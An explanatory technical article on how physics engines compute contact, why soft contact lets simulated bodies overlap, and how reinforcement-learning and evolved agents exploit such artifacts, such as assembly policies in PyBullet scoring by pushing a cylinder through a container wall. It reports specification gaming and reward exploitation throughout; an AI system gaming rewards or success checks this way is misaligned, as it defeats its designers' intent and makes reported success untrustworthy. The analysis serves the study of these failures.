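# How reinforcement learning agents exploit contact, friction and collision handling in physics engines

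## How a physics engine computes contact, and what counts as exploiting it

A physics engine is a program that computes, in small time steps, how simulated bodies move and push on one another. MuJoCo, Bullet and NVIDIA's PhysX are among the best known. Animators and game studios use physics engines, and robotics researchers use them to test controllers and train robots by trial and error. Much of this training happens in an engine first, because training on a real machine is slow and breaks things.

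Physics engines can easily compute the motion of bodies that aren't touching anything. According to *Contact Models in Robotics* (Le Lidec, Jallet and colleagues, 2023), computing the free acceleration of a humanoid with 36 degrees of freedom takes a few microseconds. Contact is harder because real contact forces come from atoms that repel each other at short range and from microscopic bumps that catch and deform as surfaces slide, which nobody can simulate at the scale of a robot. Engines use a contact model instead. *A Tutorial on Complementarity-Based Contact Models for Robotics* (Beker, Geist and colleagues, 2026) describes these models as phenomenological, meaning that their rules reproduce what touching bodies do but leave out the mechanism. Where the rules are wrong, the engine produces contact artifacts, which are contact behaviours that real bodies would not show.

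### One simulation step

A time step usually lasts one to a few milliseconds, and the engine goes through the same routine in each.

The engine first looks for pairs of bodies that touch or nearly touch, using simplified collision shapes that may differ from the ones on screen. For two convex shapes, a standard algorithm (Gilbert–Johnson–Keerthi, or GJK) finds the closest points, and a companion algorithm estimates the depth if the shapes overlap. Each contact consists of two bodies, a point on each, a direction perpendicular to the surfaces (the normal) and a signed distance d, which is negative when the bodies overlap. Mistakes can occur at this stage, and later calculations in the step cannot correct a misplaced contact. Beker and colleagues cite a comparison of eight methods for generating contact points, none of which gave correct contact information in every test case.

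Next the engine builds the contact constraints. From gravity, motor torques and current motion it works out v₀, the velocity that each contact would have at the end of the step if no contact forces acted. It also needs to know how a push at one contact changes the motion at all the others, and a matrix G, called the Delassus matrix, holds that information. The end-of-step contact velocities are then

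v = v₀ + G f Δt

where f stands for the contact forces and Δt for the time step. Because of G, the contacts do not separate into small independent problems. More load under a robot's left foot changes what happens under its right.

The solver then searches for forces f that make the velocities v obey the contact laws. Finally, the engine multiplies the new velocities by Δt and adds the result to the positions. According to MuJoCo's documentation, its step function follows the same order, computing accelerations from the current state and then integrating over the time step.

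Two solid bodies can start to overlap at several points in this routine. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (Abuelsamen, 2026), a survey of robot hands and their simulators, traces the overlap to the compliance (built-in softness) of the constraints, solvers that stop early, and leftover approach speed that the position update turns into overlap.

Collision detection and contact solving can also come from different engines. Newton, an open-source simulator, can run MuJoCo's solver on contacts from either MuJoCo's collision detection or, according to Newton's *MuJoCo Integration* page, Newton's own collision pipeline. The engine name given in a paper is therefore not always enough to identify which contact code produced the result.

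### Three laws of ideal dry contact

For rigid, dry bodies, the solver's target usually combines three laws. Below, vₙ is the speed at which two bodies separate along the normal at the end of the step, vₜ is their sliding velocity, fₙ is the normal force, fₜ is the friction force and μ is the friction coefficient.

The Signorini condition says that bodies do not overlap and do not pull on each other:

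d + vₙ Δt ≥ 0,  fₙ ≥ 0,  fₙ (d + vₙ Δt) = 0

The product in the last part can only be zero if one of its factors is zero. Either the gap is still open at the end of the step and the force is zero, or the bodies end the step exactly touching and may push on each other. For example, suppose a 1 kg ball is 1 mm above the floor and falling at 1 m/s, with a time step of 2 ms and no gravity. Without a contact force, the ball would finish the step 1 mm inside the floor. The condition allows a downward speed of at most 0.5 m/s, so the solver applies 250 N for one step and the ball arrives exactly at the surface. Another 250 N in the following step stops it. A real ball would not slow down in two equal steps, but the result is close enough for most purposes.

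Coulomb's law limits friction to a fixed fraction of the normal force:

‖fₜ‖ ≤ μ fₙ

A 1 kg block presses on a level floor with about 9.8 N. With a friction coefficient of μ = 0.5, the floor can resist a horizontal push of up to 4.9 N in any direction. The contact forces that Coulomb's friction law permits fill a cone around the surface normal, called the friction cone.

The maximum dissipation principle, which Jean-Jacques Moreau formulated, covers sliding. Friction then removes energy as fast as Coulomb's limit permits, so it has its full size and points straight against the motion:

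fₜ = −μ fₙ vₜ / ‖vₜ‖  whenever vₜ ≠ 0

Each law is simple alone, but together they allow each contact to lift off, stick or slide. The solver cannot determine in advance which will happen, because that depends on the velocities it is trying to compute. Ten contacts allow 3¹⁰, or 59,049, combinations. Beker and colleagues attribute the difficulty to two unknowns, the direction in which each contact slips and the amount of friction it can sustain, and report that no known algorithm solves the exact problem in polynomial time. The problem may also have more than one solution. For example, a rigid four-legged table's weight can be divided among its legs in many ways that all produce the same motion, so the computed forces depend on the choice of solver.

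### What each family of engines gives up

An engine must repeat this calculation hundreds of times per simulated second, so most engines solve an easier problem. Le Lidec and colleagues classify these simplified problems by which physical laws they preserve.

| Family of formulations | Engines | Signorini | Coulomb | Maximum dissipation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear complementarity | Bullet, ODE, PhysX | kept | given up | given up |
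| Convex relaxation | MuJoCo, Drake | given up | kept | kept |
| Full nonlinear | Kamino | kept | kept | kept |

Linear complementarity is the oldest of these compromises in common use, and the Open Dynamics Engine (ODE) was one of the first open-source simulators to adopt it. The method replaces the round friction cone with a pyramid, usually four-sided. This turns the curved constraint into flat ones, but it also makes grip depend on direction.

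MuJoCo and the robotics simulator Drake keep the round friction cone but make the contact problem convex, or roughly bowl-shaped, so that any method that keeps going downhill reaches the bottom. MuJoCo's designers chose this approach because, according to its documentation, both linear and nonlinear complementarity problems are NP-hard, while their formulation reduces to convex optimisation. To make the problem convex, the designers drop the de Saxcé correction, μ‖vₜ‖, from the exact equations. Without this term, sliding affects motion along the normal, and a sliding body can experience a normal force while a small gap separates it from the floor.

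The full nonlinear problem keeps the correction, which adds a normal component proportional to slip speed so that a sliding contact neither separates nor sinks in. *Kamino* (2026) presents a GPU simulator that solves this problem. RaiSim, a simulator that helped bring learned walking to real four-legged robots, falls between the families. It restores the Signorini condition but loses maximum dissipation, so its friction need not directly oppose the motion.

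The table makes the engines look slightly more accurate than they are, because it classifies their contact laws as formulated and leaves out the errors they add when computing them. MuJoCo, for instance, softens its contacts to make the solution unique, and Le Lidec and colleagues point out that this also relaxes Coulomb's law. Even an engine that keeps all three laws depends on the contact points its collision detection supplies.

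PhysX's flat-sided friction puts it in the linear complementarity family, but as Abuelsamen notes, it does not solve a linear complementarity problem. It uses a scheme called Temporal Gauss-Seidel. Gauss-Seidel solvers go from contact to contact, correct the force at each one as if the others were already right, and repeat until they converge or reach an iteration limit. This is fast and often good enough. But when Le Lidec and colleagues stacked a 1,000 kg cube on a 1 g cube, their own contact-by-contact solvers reached the limit before converging and produced unrealistic motion. So a wrong force in an engine of this kind may come from the friction model or from a calculation that stopped too soon, and these problems need different fixes.

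### Why learning finds errors that testers miss

In reinforcement learning, a policy is the learned rule that chooses the agent's actions based on what it observes. An episode is one attempt at the task. The program sets up a scene, the policy chooses actions and the engine computes the consequences, with many physics steps to each action. *When the Simulator Fails, Not the Policy* (Zhou, Wu and colleagues, 2026) examines robot benchmarks in which a physics step lasts 2 or 4 ms and one action spans tens of steps. The episode ends when the policy has used all its allowed actions or when it passes a success check, which is a scripted test such as whether the can is in the basket. The program computes a numerical reward from the simulated state, and the learning algorithm adjusts the policy to collect more of it, with no step in this loop that compares the engine with the real world.

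Training can involve billions of calls to a simulator, according to Le Lidec and colleagues. Abuelsamen quotes a rate of 150,000 environment steps per second, or 540 million an hour, for Isaac Gym, NVIDIA's PhysX-based training simulator, running 16,384 copies of a robot hand on one graphics processor. A person watching one such hand in real time, at 60 control steps a second, sees 216,000 steps an hour. If a contact error turns up once in a million steps, it will occur about 540 times in an hour of training, but a person watching for an hour will probably not see it.

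The number of trials is only half of the explanation, because the algorithm also reinforces whatever increases reward. If a contact error carries the robot forward, the update makes the actions that led to it more likely, so the error becomes more frequent and later updates refine the timing. A human tester who found the same glitch might ignore it and restart. Evolutionary search reinforces errors more crudely, by copying high scorers with random changes. Lehman, Clune and colleagues, in *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution*, a collection of first-hand anecdotes from that field, observe that evolution sometimes amplifies minor flaws in simulated physics. Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020), in *Specification gaming*, add that a very good learning algorithm may find an intricate unintended solution that a poorer one would miss. An engine that shows no problems with one algorithm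 may therefore still be exploited by another.

Most engine errors are of no use to a policy. An error that moves objects at random lowers the reward as often as it raises it, and training discourages the policy from triggering an error that always lowers the reward. A policy can learn to exploit an error only if the error raises the reward on average and the policy can cause it.

### When a behaviour counts as a contact exploit

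Krakovna and colleagues define specification gaming as behaviour that satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome. They include the exploitation of simulator bugs, reasoning that a designer who trusts faulty physics has misspecified the task. This classification is reasonable for judging whether the agent did what its designer wanted, but it is too coarse for someone who has to repair the system, because a bad reward and a bad contact model need different repairs, often by different people.

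A narrower term helps here. A contact exploit is a learned behaviour that earns reward because of a contact artifact and would lose that reward without it. Three tests follow from the definition:

1. The behaviour gains reward.
2. The gain depends on contact behaviour that real bodies lack.
3. The gain vanishes when someone removes the error.

Zhou and colleagues describe a physics artifact that usually doesn't count as exploitation, because the policy usually doesn't benefit from it. Their policies placed an object correctly, but the engine then threw it out of its container and the benchmark recorded a failure.

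The most famous creatures in this literature fail for another reason. In 1994 the computer graphics researcher Karl Sims evolved virtual animals made of connected blocks, selecting bodies and control systems together for swimming, walking or jumping. Fitness for walking was average ground velocity over a lifetime of ten simulated seconds. According to Lehman and colleagues, Sims hoped the animals would evolve clever limbs or snakelike motion, but they evolved to be tall and rigid and to fall over. Some also somersaulted to travel further.

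A stiff column that topples about its base moves its centre of mass sideways by roughly half its height, so a taller creature gains more fitness, which serves as the reward here, without any control. A real column of the same height would also fall. The energy for the motion comes from the height of the centre of mass at the start, and the engine adds none. The creatures therefore exploited a loophole in the fitness measure under correct physics, which is not a contact exploit. Sims fixed the measure by giving each creature time to release its initial potential energy before its motion began to count.

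Peter Krcah had the same problem on a different simulation platform while evolving creatures to jump. When fitness was the greatest height reached by the centre of gravity, some creatures grew into towers. Krcah then switched to the height of whichever block had started lowest. Evolution produced a creature with a heavy head on a long pole, which kicked off, fell head first and swung its foot into the air. It scored nearly ten times better without jumping, and again the physics was sound.

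Sims's swimmers show that a real engine error is not sufficient either. Some of them twitched small body parts very fast, which made errors accumulate in the numerical integration, and the surplus energy drove them through the water at unrealistic speed. This exploited the simulator but did not involve contact, so a better contact model would not have prevented it. In *Evolved Virtual Creatures*, Sims offers a reel of outtakes showing "unexpected methods of cheating", a phrase that could cover both scoring loopholes and engine faults.

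The removal test takes the most work. A contact error can occur while a policy is succeeding without causing the success. For example, a gripper may sink slightly into a peg that it would have carried just as well in a perfect simulation. The test is to remove the error and hold everything else fixed, for example by replaying a recorded episode with one engine setting changed, as Zhou and colleagues do. Even then, a lower score doesn't prove that the policy depended on the error, because the new setting may also disturb contacts that the policy was using legitimately.

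Failure on a real robot is a poor substitute for this test, because the robot's cameras and motors also differ from the simulated ones. Abuelsamen finds that where researchers have identified why a policy did worse on hardware, the cause was usually perception or actuation rather than contact.

Many published cases meet only the first two tests. Researchers report a high score and a motion that no real body could make, then fix the engine or move on without measuring what the same behaviour would have earned under better physics. Other reports establish less. Krakovna and colleagues describe a simulated robot that was supposed to learn to walk but instead hooked its legs together and slid along the ground. They plausibly attribute this to a simulator bug, but do not identify the bug. The slide could have come from too little friction between the feet and the floor, or from a fault in how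 the engine handled the two legs pressing against each other.

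## How soft contact lets bodies overlap

In most engines, two simulated legs that press against each other overlap by a few micrometres to a few centimetres instead of stopping at the surface as they should. Of the causes that Abuelsamen lists, leftover approach speed matters less with a shorter time step, and stopping the solver early matters less with more iterations. Designers add compliance on purpose, and the overlap it causes remains even when the engine solves its equations perfectly.

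### Overlap from speed and from unfinished calculations

If two bodies still approach each other at 0.05 m/s after the solver has finished, a 2 ms step adds 0.1 mm of overlap.

The first touch can add to the overlap. According to MuJoCo's *Computation* chapter, a contact produces force only when the distance between two shapes is below the collision margin. If the margin is zero, the shapes must meet or overlap first. A foot coming down at 1 m/s moves 2 mm in a 2 ms step, so it can be almost 2 mm inside the floor before any contact force acts on it. The exact Signorini condition avoids this because it applies to the gap at the end of the step.

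Stopping the solver early causes the largest errors when a heavy body rests on a light one. If a 10 kg block sits on a 0.1 kg plate on the floor, the floor has to push up with 99 N. A Gauss-Seidel solver that starts from zero force and corrects the floor contact first sets the floor force to only 1 N, the weight of the plate, because the force between block and plate is still zero. It then sets the force between block and plate to about 1 N, and the next sweep raises the floor force to about 2 N. Each sweep adds at most the weight of one plate, so the floor force is about 9 N after 10 sweeps and about 39 N after 50. If the engine stopped after 50 sweeps, the block and plate would accelerate into the floor at more than half the acceleration of gravity.

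Engines can reduce this problem by starting each calculation from the previous step's forces, as MuJoCo does. This works well for a stack at rest, but less well when a load has just arrived. MuJoCo's default solver also updates all contacts together, and according to the documentation it usually takes around 5 iterations and rarely more than 20. MuJoCo includes an optional check that works backwards from the computed motion to the forces and records any mismatch. The check detects unfinished calculations but not compliance, because the backward calculation uses the same soft contact model.

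### Compliance in MuJoCo

More iterations cannot remove compliance, because the softness is part of the problem that the solver solves. MuJoCo finds its contact forces f by minimising

½ fᵀ(G + R) f + fᵀ(a₀ − a_ref)

over all the forces that the friction cones allow. G is again the Delassus matrix. The acceleration a₀ is what the contacts would have without contact forces, and a_ref is the acceleration that a spring and damper would produce while pushing the surfaces apart. R holds one positive number for each constraint and makes it give way under force. With R at zero the contact would be hard. MuJoCo does not allow that value, although users can build models that are hard for practical purposes.

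Users set R indirectly, through a number between 0 and 1 called the impedance. Writing s for the impedance, MuJoCo computes R = Â(1 − s)/s, where  is an estimate of how readily the bodies accelerate when something pushes them at that contact. For a single free body this is 1 divided by its mass. The motion at a single contact is then approximately

p̈ = (1 − s) a − s (b ṗ + k p)

Here p is the overlap depth, ṗ and p̈ are its speed and acceleration, and a is the acceleration into the surface that the load would cause without a contact force. So the contact cancels a fraction s of the load at once, and a spring of stiffness k and a damper of strength b resist the rest. *Fundamental Challenges in Deep Learning for Stiff Contact Dynamics* (2021) gives the same equation and traces the spring and damper to Baumgarte's method, an established way to stop simulated constraints from drifting.

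Two groups of settings control these quantities. The first, solref, contains a time constant T and a damping ratio ζ, which default to 0.02 seconds and 1. The time constant sets how quickly the contact force acts to reduce an overlap. A damping ratio of 1 makes this correction as fast as possible without bouncing.

The other group, solimp, contains five numbers that make the impedance depend on depth. By default, s is 0.9 when the surfaces just touch and rises to 0.95 at a depth of 1 mm, where it stays. The remaining two numbers set the shape of the curve in between. With s_w for the impedance at full depth, MuJoCo computes the spring and damper as

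b = 2 / (s_w T),  k = s / (s_w² T² ζ²)

Other simulators use these settings too. Newton converts its own contact stiffness and damping into solref, and falls back to 0.02 and 1 when either the stiffness or the damping is zero or negative. Genesis follows the solref and solimp convention, according to its *Rigid constraint model* page, and scales contact stiffness so that light and heavy bodies respond alike.

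### How deep a body rests under its own weight

For a body at rest, p̈ and ṗ are zero, which leaves s k p = (1 − s) a. If the impedance is constant, k is 1/(s T² ζ²), and the depth is

p = a (1 − s) T² ζ²

Gravity gives every body the same acceleration a, 9.81 m/s², and the formula contains no mass. With the default time constant and an impedance of 0.9, the depth is 9.81 × 0.1 × 0.02² = 0.00039 m, or 0.39 mm. With an impedance of 0.95, it is 0.20 mm. The default impedance varies with depth between these two values, and solving the full equation with it gives 0.37 mm. A 10 g nut and a 10 kg block would both rest 0.37 mm inside the floor.

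MuJoCo in effect gives heavier bodies stiffer contact springs, because the regularization term R contains the inverse of the mass. A mattress has the same springs for everyone, so a heavier person sinks deeper.

This calculation assumes one frictionless contact with a fixed surface, a solver that has converged, and an exact value of Â. Real models depart from all of these:

- A box standing on four corner contacts rests only about 0.1 mm deep, because each contact carries a quarter of the weight but MuJoCo sets its softness as if it carried everything. The number of contact points that collision detection returns therefore changes the depth.
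- MuJoCo estimates  once, with the robot in its initial pose, and averages over directions. According to its documentation the errors are usually modest, but they can become significant for long chains of links far from that pose. An optional setting computes the exact value at every step.
- The friction pyramid, which is MuJoCo's default, produces slightly different soft behaviour from the round cone.

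The time constant has the strongest effect because it is squared in the formula. Reducing it from 20 ms to 4 ms makes the contact about 25 times shallower. But a designer who hardens only one of the two bodies gets a much smaller reduction, since MuJoCo by default averages the solref values of the two shapes. If a part at 4 ms touches a finger at 20 ms, the contact has a time constant of 12 ms, and the overlap is still 36% as deep as when both were at 20 ms.

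The time constant should also be at least twice the time step, because a stiffer spring can make the simulation unstable. MuJoCo enforces this limit, which is 4 ms for a 2 ms step, unless the user turns the safeguard off. A longer time step can therefore force the contact to be softer, even though compliance and time-step error are separate sources of overlap. In September 2026, MuJoCo's developers added an experimental integrator called discrete, which solves for contact forces and the position update together. It keeps contacts stable at any time constant but adds damping.

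### How pressing and impact increase the depth

A policy cannot change solref or solimp, but it can control how hard it presses. If it pushes a part of mass m against a fixed surface with force F, the load acceleration becomes 9.81 + F/m. For a light part, F/m quickly becomes much larger than 9.81.

| Mass of part | Load | Acceleration without contact | Resting depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| any | own weight | 9.81 m/s² | 0.37 mm |
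| 1 kg | own weight + 10 N | 19.8 m/s² | 0.57 mm |
| 100 g | own weight + 10 N | 110 m/s² | 2.2 mm |
| 10 g | own weight + 10 N | 1,010 m/s² | 20 mm |

These figures use the default settings and the same assumptions as before. Beyond 1 mm the impedance is constant, so the depth grows in proportion to the force. A 10 g part then behaves as if it rested on a 500 N/m spring, sinking 2 mm for every newton. The last row is more a warning about the settings than a prediction, because most 10 g parts are less than 20 mm thick. Long before that depth, the shortest way out of the overlap may be through the opposite face.

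The *Computation* chapter describes the resting depth under a constant external load as independent of mass. By the equation above, this holds for a load that grows with the mass, such as gravity, but not for a fixed push from a gripper. The contact between the finger and the part is also soft because the lighter body dominates Â.

A policy can exploit this overlap because pushing harder makes it deeper. Every object resting under gravity sinks by the same fraction of a millimetre, whatever the policy does. But a policy rewarded for moving a part further down can gain some of that distance by pressing harder, and assembly policies have done so. Shortening the time constant to 4 ms reduces the 20 mm depth in the table to just under 1 mm, which is still larger than the clearance in many tight fits.

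Speed works in a similar way. When a body hits a surface at speed v₀, the same equation with constant impedance and ζ = 1, leaving gravity aside, gives

p(t) = v₀ t e^(−t/T)

The overlap is deepest at t = T, where it reaches v₀T/e. With the default time constant, a body that hits at 1 m/s sinks about 7 mm over 20 ms, or ten steps of 2 ms. The maximum depth again does not depend on mass. A foot that strikes the floor at that speed therefore spends a noticeable part of its stance below ground level, although the same foot at rest would sink less than half a millimetre.

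### The equivalent settings in Bullet, ODE and PhysX

Bullet and ODE use two parameters where MuJoCo uses solref and solimp. The error reduction parameter (ERP) is the fraction of an existing overlap that the engine tries to remove in one step. Constraint force mixing (CFM) lets a contact give way in proportion to the force on it. Together they set the separation speed that the solver aims for:

vₙ = ERP · p/Δt − CFM · fₙ

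At rest vₙ is zero, so the depth is p = CFM · Δt · fₙ / ERP. This formula has no mass term either, but its load is a force instead of an acceleration, so the result is reversed. Under its own weight, a 1 kg block sinks 100 times as deep as a 10 g part. A 10 N push adds the same depth to both, which is 0.1 mm with a 2 ms step, an ERP of 0.2 and a CFM of 0.001 m/(N·s). So a policy that presses hard on light parts can gain a lot of depth in MuJoCo and very little in ODE, even if a designer has tuned the two engines to give the same depth for a 1 kg block at rest.

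Setting CFM to zero removes the compliance and leaves only the overlap from speed and early stopping. In a benchmark of physics engines, Legged Robotics ran Bullet with both CFM and ERP at zero. By the formula, contacts with those settings do not give way under load, but the engine also does nothing to remove existing overlap.

PhysX has no exact counterpart to these parameters. It treats contact as rigid unless the user gives a material a contact stiffness and damping. Without them, bodies under load overlap mainly because the solver stops iterating before it converges and because the engine limits how fast it pushes overlapping bodies apart. *Dojo* (Howell, Le Cleac'h and colleagues, 2022) nevertheless lists PhysX as an engine with soft contact, which is understandable because a rigid contact also gives way under load when the solver hasn't finished computing it.

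### A simulated hand at different time steps

Time step and contact model interact, and the best-known test of the combination uses a simulated grasp. Erez, Tassa and Todorov, in *Simulation Tools for Model-Based Robotics* (2015), built a 35-joint arm and hand modelled on the Shadow Hand, closed its fingers around a capsule with simple springs, and let the arm swing. They repeated the test with time steps doubling from 1/64 ms to 32 ms and recorded the largest step at which the hand still held the capsule at the end.

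| Engine | Largest time step that kept the object |
|---|---|
| Bullet | 1/32 ms |
| ODE | 1/4 ms |
| PhysX | 2 ms |
| MuJoCo | 16 ms |

The extremes differ by a factor of 512. Because the steps double, each value is accurate only to a factor of two, so the true ratio could be between about 250 and 1,000. Havok, a games engine used in the other tests, is missing because the authors could not get a joint controller to work in it.

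The grasp held the capsule in all four engines when the time step was small enough, so their contact models all predict a stable grasp. The engines differ in how large the step can get before the grasp fails.

The three authors developed MuJoCo, which they disclose. They restricted the models to features that every engine supports, but the simulations still differed in how they damped the finger springs, which is unrelated to contact. MuJoCo used its built-in implicit damping, which tolerates large time steps. For Bullet and ODE, the authors wrote their own controllers, and at least the Bullet controller applied damping explicitly, which is more likely to become unstable. Both engines did become unstable on this model at larger time steps. The test therefore shows that the simulations as a whole failed at very different time steps, but it is weaker evidence about the engines' contact models.

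Erez and colleagues expected ODE to have difficulty at timesteps above 1 ms even with implicit damping. They based this on the DARPA Virtual Robotics Challenge, a competition with a simulated Atlas humanoid, where an experienced team used ODE and the simulation was borderline usable for at least six of the programme's nine months. Grasping with a many-jointed hand caused trouble for even longer. The engines have all changed since 2015, so the ranking is not a reliable guide to current versions.

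More importantly for overlap, their main accuracy measure only detects errors that shrink with the time step, because it compares each engine with its own result at 1/64 ms. MuJoCo scored far better than the other engines on this measure. But a body that rests 0.37 mm inside the floor at both 1/64 ms and 2 ms counts as perfectly accurate, because both runs contain the same compliance.

### A humanoid dropped on the floor

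The Dojo paper measures overlap more directly, using a physics engine, also called Dojo, that solves the full nonlinear contact problem. Howell and colleagues dropped a model of Atlas with eight contact points onto the floor, at 65 simulation steps per second. Dojo kept the feet out of the floor to machine precision, meaning the remaining error was about as small as the computer's number format can represent. MuJoCo let the feet sink by centimetres and was unstable at such a low rate.

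A rate of 65 Hz means a time step of 15.4 ms, several times longer than usual for MuJoCo. Howell and colleagues note that it typically needs hundreds to thousands of steps per second. At 15.4 ms, MuJoCo's safeguard raises the time constant to at least 31 ms, so the impact formula gives about 11 mm of overlap for a foot landing at 1 m/s. The foot also travels 15 mm between collision checks. MuJoCo's equations therefore predict centimetres of overlap in this test, which is little evidence of how a walking robot would behave at 2 ms. As with the grasp test, the engine that did best was written by the people who ran the test.

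Howell and colleagues also argue that users often cannot fix the problem by tuning. As they make the contact harder, the optimisation becomes ill-conditioned, so small numerical errors have large effects on the answer. MuJoCo's documentation gives a more optimistic account of hard contact. The disagreement is partly about how hard the contact needs to be, which depends on the task, since a foot can tolerate more error than a peg in a tight hole.

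The newer solver in *LODOS-v2* (Beker, Geist and Martius, 2026) makes it easier to test the contact law on its own, because one mode reproduces MuJoCo's contact dynamics and another solves the exact problem. The exact mode also adds a positive diagonal term to G to make the problem solvable. This term acts as a penalty, which the solver repeatedly re-centres on its latest answer. The penalty disappears once the answers stop changing, so the term helps the solver without leaving the contact soft. The benchmarks compare speed and do not report how deeply bodies overlap.

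They describe artificial compliance as an artifact of MuJoCo's convex relaxation. R is the more specific cause of the resting depth calculated above. According to MuJoCo's documentation, the convex and hard complementarity problems have the same solution when there is no friction. The resting depth also shrinks to zero as the impedance approaches 1.

### Why published depths are hard to compare

With its default settings and a 2 ms step, MuJoCo's equation gives a penetration depth of 0.37 mm for a block at rest, 7 mm for an impact at 1 m/s and 20 mm for a 10 g part under a 10 N push. Reporting any one of these as "the penetration depth in MuJoCo" would mislead readers, even though the figure is correct. Abuelsamen makes the same point about simulated hands, where the depth depends on the chosen compliance and not on the engine.

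Two reported overlap depths are comparable only if the load, masses, number of contact points, time step and contact settings match, and if both papers measure the same thing. Papers may report the maximum depth during an episode or the average depth at rest, and they may measure it between the simplified collision shapes or between the detailed surfaces shown on screen.

In Abuelsamen's survey of 113 learning-based methods for robot hands, the papers that report how far a hand sinks into an object measure it in a reference pose, such as a planned grasp, before the physics engine has applied any force. BimanGrasp, a method for generating two-handed grasps, rejects a grasp when its total penetration exceeds 1.5 mm. Even in a grasp that passes this filter, the fingers may sink further into the object once they start to squeeze, by an amount that depends on the object's weight and the engine's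 contact compliance.

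## Assembly policies that succeed by pushing parts through each other

Overlap between simulated objects is more likely to change the result in assembly than in most other tasks, because a peg that can sink half a millimetre into the wall of a hole may enter a hole that is too small for it. In a grasping task, a finger that sinks that far into a mug still holds the mug.

### Why insertion is so exposed

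The clearance of a fit is the gap between the two parts. If a round peg has a radius of 35 mm and its hole a radius of 40 mm, the radial clearance is 5 mm, and an upright peg in the hole overlaps the wall if it is more than 5 mm off centre. Researchers often train assembly policies with clearances of about 0.5 mm, which is close to the 0.37 mm that a body sinks into the floor under its own weight with MuJoCo's default settings.

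In *CRISP*, Lee, Park and colleagues (2026) measured the overlap during insertion. They dropped a peg 5 cm across and 10 cm long into a tight hole, with a tilt of half a degree and almost no friction. They recorded the deepest overlap at every 2 ms step and averaged these values over the insertion. They compared MuJoCo, NVIDIA's PhysX-based Isaac Sim and their own engine, CRISP, which solves the full nonlinear contact problem. The CRISP figures below come from the more accurate of its two solvers, and all values are in micrometres (thousandths of a millimetre).

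| Tolerance | MuJoCo | Isaac Sim | CRISP, same type of shape as MuJoCo | CRISP, purpose-built shapes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 756 | 48 | 148 | 44 |
| 100 | 1,350 | 23 | 108 | 26 |
| 50 | 1,329 | failed | 79 | 38 |

In MuJoCo, the average overlap was roughly 4 to 27 times the tolerance. Lee and colleagues attribute this partly to compliance and partly to collision detection, which can miss contact points between shapes of the type they used. Compliance under the peg's weight accounts for at most about half of the overlap, so missed contacts and impact speed probably cause much of the rest. Even in CRISP, the parts overlapped by more than the tolerance in the tightest hole when it used the same type of shape as MuJoCo.

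In a second test, with a nut turning down a bolt, MuJoCo's average overlap depth was only 66 to 68 micrometres, close to Isaac Sim's. But the researchers measured the depth in this test at the contact points each engine had detected, so they missed any overlap that the collision detection missed.

Stiffer contact reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. In *Blind Precise Assembly*, Bronars, Park and colleagues (2026) set MuJoCo's contact time constant to 2 ms, a tenth of the default, and dropped frictionless pegs into 16 mm holes. Pegs up to 20 micrometres too large still went in, even when the collision shapes matched the parts exactly.

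Policies could not earn reward this way if the success check rejected overlapping parts, but the usual check tests only where the part ends up. *IndustReal* (Tang, Lin and colleagues, 2023), for example, counts an insertion as successful if the base of the peg is within 3 mm of the base of the hole in height and a set of reference points is within 10 cm of the target. The height condition decides nearly every case. That is sensible for real pegs, which can reach the bottom only by going down the hole, but a simulated peg that got there through the wall would also pass.

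### The same peg task in two engines

*Midas* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2022) provides the most direct evidence that a trained policy ends up with parts inside each other. Midas is a robot simulator built on Incremental Potential Contact, a method that prevents any overlap. It computes each time step by minimising an energy, part of which rises steeply as two surfaces come very close. This repulsion can start at a distance as small as a ten-thousandth of a millimetre. Before accepting a trial motion, the solver also checks the whole path for collisions, so the surfaces cannot cross between one position and the next.

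Chen and colleagues trained a parallel-jaw gripper to lower a cylinder with a radius of 35 mm into a container with an inner radius of 40 mm. Each episode began with the cylinder at a random position above the opening. The policy observed the cylinder's position and set three velocities for the gripper. Its reward had two parts:

- At each step, it earned reward in proportion to the cylinder's downward speed inside the container, and lost reward otherwise.
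- On reaching the target depth, it received a bonus of 100 + 100 (1 − s/S), where s is the number of steps used and S the maximum allowed.

Neither part depends on whether the cylinder is inside the container's wall, and the success check tested only depth. The researchers then ran the same training in Midas and in PyBullet, the Python version of Bullet.

After about 20 training iterations, the policy trained in Midas succeeded in over 90% of tests and the one trained in Bullet in around 75%. After 30 iterations, the researchers tested each policy 200 times and plotted the final position of the cylinder's centre in each successful attempt. All the Midas positions were within 5 mm of the container's axis, where the cylinder physically fits, but 95% of the Bullet positions were farther away. If the Bullet policy still succeeded about 75% of the time, only about 4% of its attempts ended in a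 position that a real cylinder could occupy.

This result clearly meets two of the three tests for a contact exploit, because the policy collected the bonus and did so in positions that real bodies cannot reach. The evidence is weaker for the third test, whether removing the error makes the reward disappear, because the comparison is between two separately trained policies and nobody ran the finished Bullet policy in Midas.

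The policy might also have succeeded in Midas. If it had learned to move down while drifting to one side, the cylinder would end up inside the wall in Bullet. In Midas, the wall would stop the drift, and the cylinder might slide down it to the same depth and earn the same bonus. The Midas policy's own final positions lay near the edge of the circle, so the cylinder could evidently reach the bottom while close to the wall. Therefore, although 95% of successes ended in overlap, the share that needed it could be much smaller.

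The success rates also weaken the argument that Bullet's errors made the task easy. When the researchers enlarged the cylinder to a radius of 39 mm, which left a clearance of 1 mm, the policy trained in Midas for 20 iterations still succeeded in 85 of 100 tests, while the one trained in Bullet succeeded in 2. If the Bullet policy could push the cylinder through the wall, it should have succeeded more often than the Midas policy, which had to find the hole, and the tighter fit should hardly have mattered.

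One likely reason is PyBullet's collision margin, which the researchers describe as 1 mm and not adjustable by the user. A margin of that size would use up the whole clearance. The engine may therefore have made opposite errors on the same task, stopping the cylinder at an opening it should fit through and letting it sink into the wall once it was inside.

Chen and colleagues do not trace the overlap to a particular setting. One possible cause is the gripper's velocity control, because a motor commanded to keep moving sideways goes on pressing the cylinder into the wall. Another is a mismatch between the container's collision shape and its real shape, in which case the engine might have registered no overlap at all.

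### A margin that blocks and a wall that gives way

The *Midas* paper also includes three tests with scripted motions instead of learned ones, and they show Bullet's contact errors working against the robot.

In one test, a gripper lowered beams 5 mm, 9 mm and 9.9 mm wide into a 10 mm notch in another beam. All three went in with Midas, but only the 5 mm beam did with PyBullet. The researchers attribute the failures to the 1 mm collision margin. A USB plug also went into its port with Midas, but not with Bullet, even after the researchers had divided both shapes into many small convex pieces.

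The remaining test was to pick up a cup with walls about 2 mm thick and put it down nearby. In Bullet, one jaw of the gripper went through the wall, and the cup stayed stuck to the gripper when the jaws opened. Midas moved the cup without any overlap, even with ten times the gripping force.

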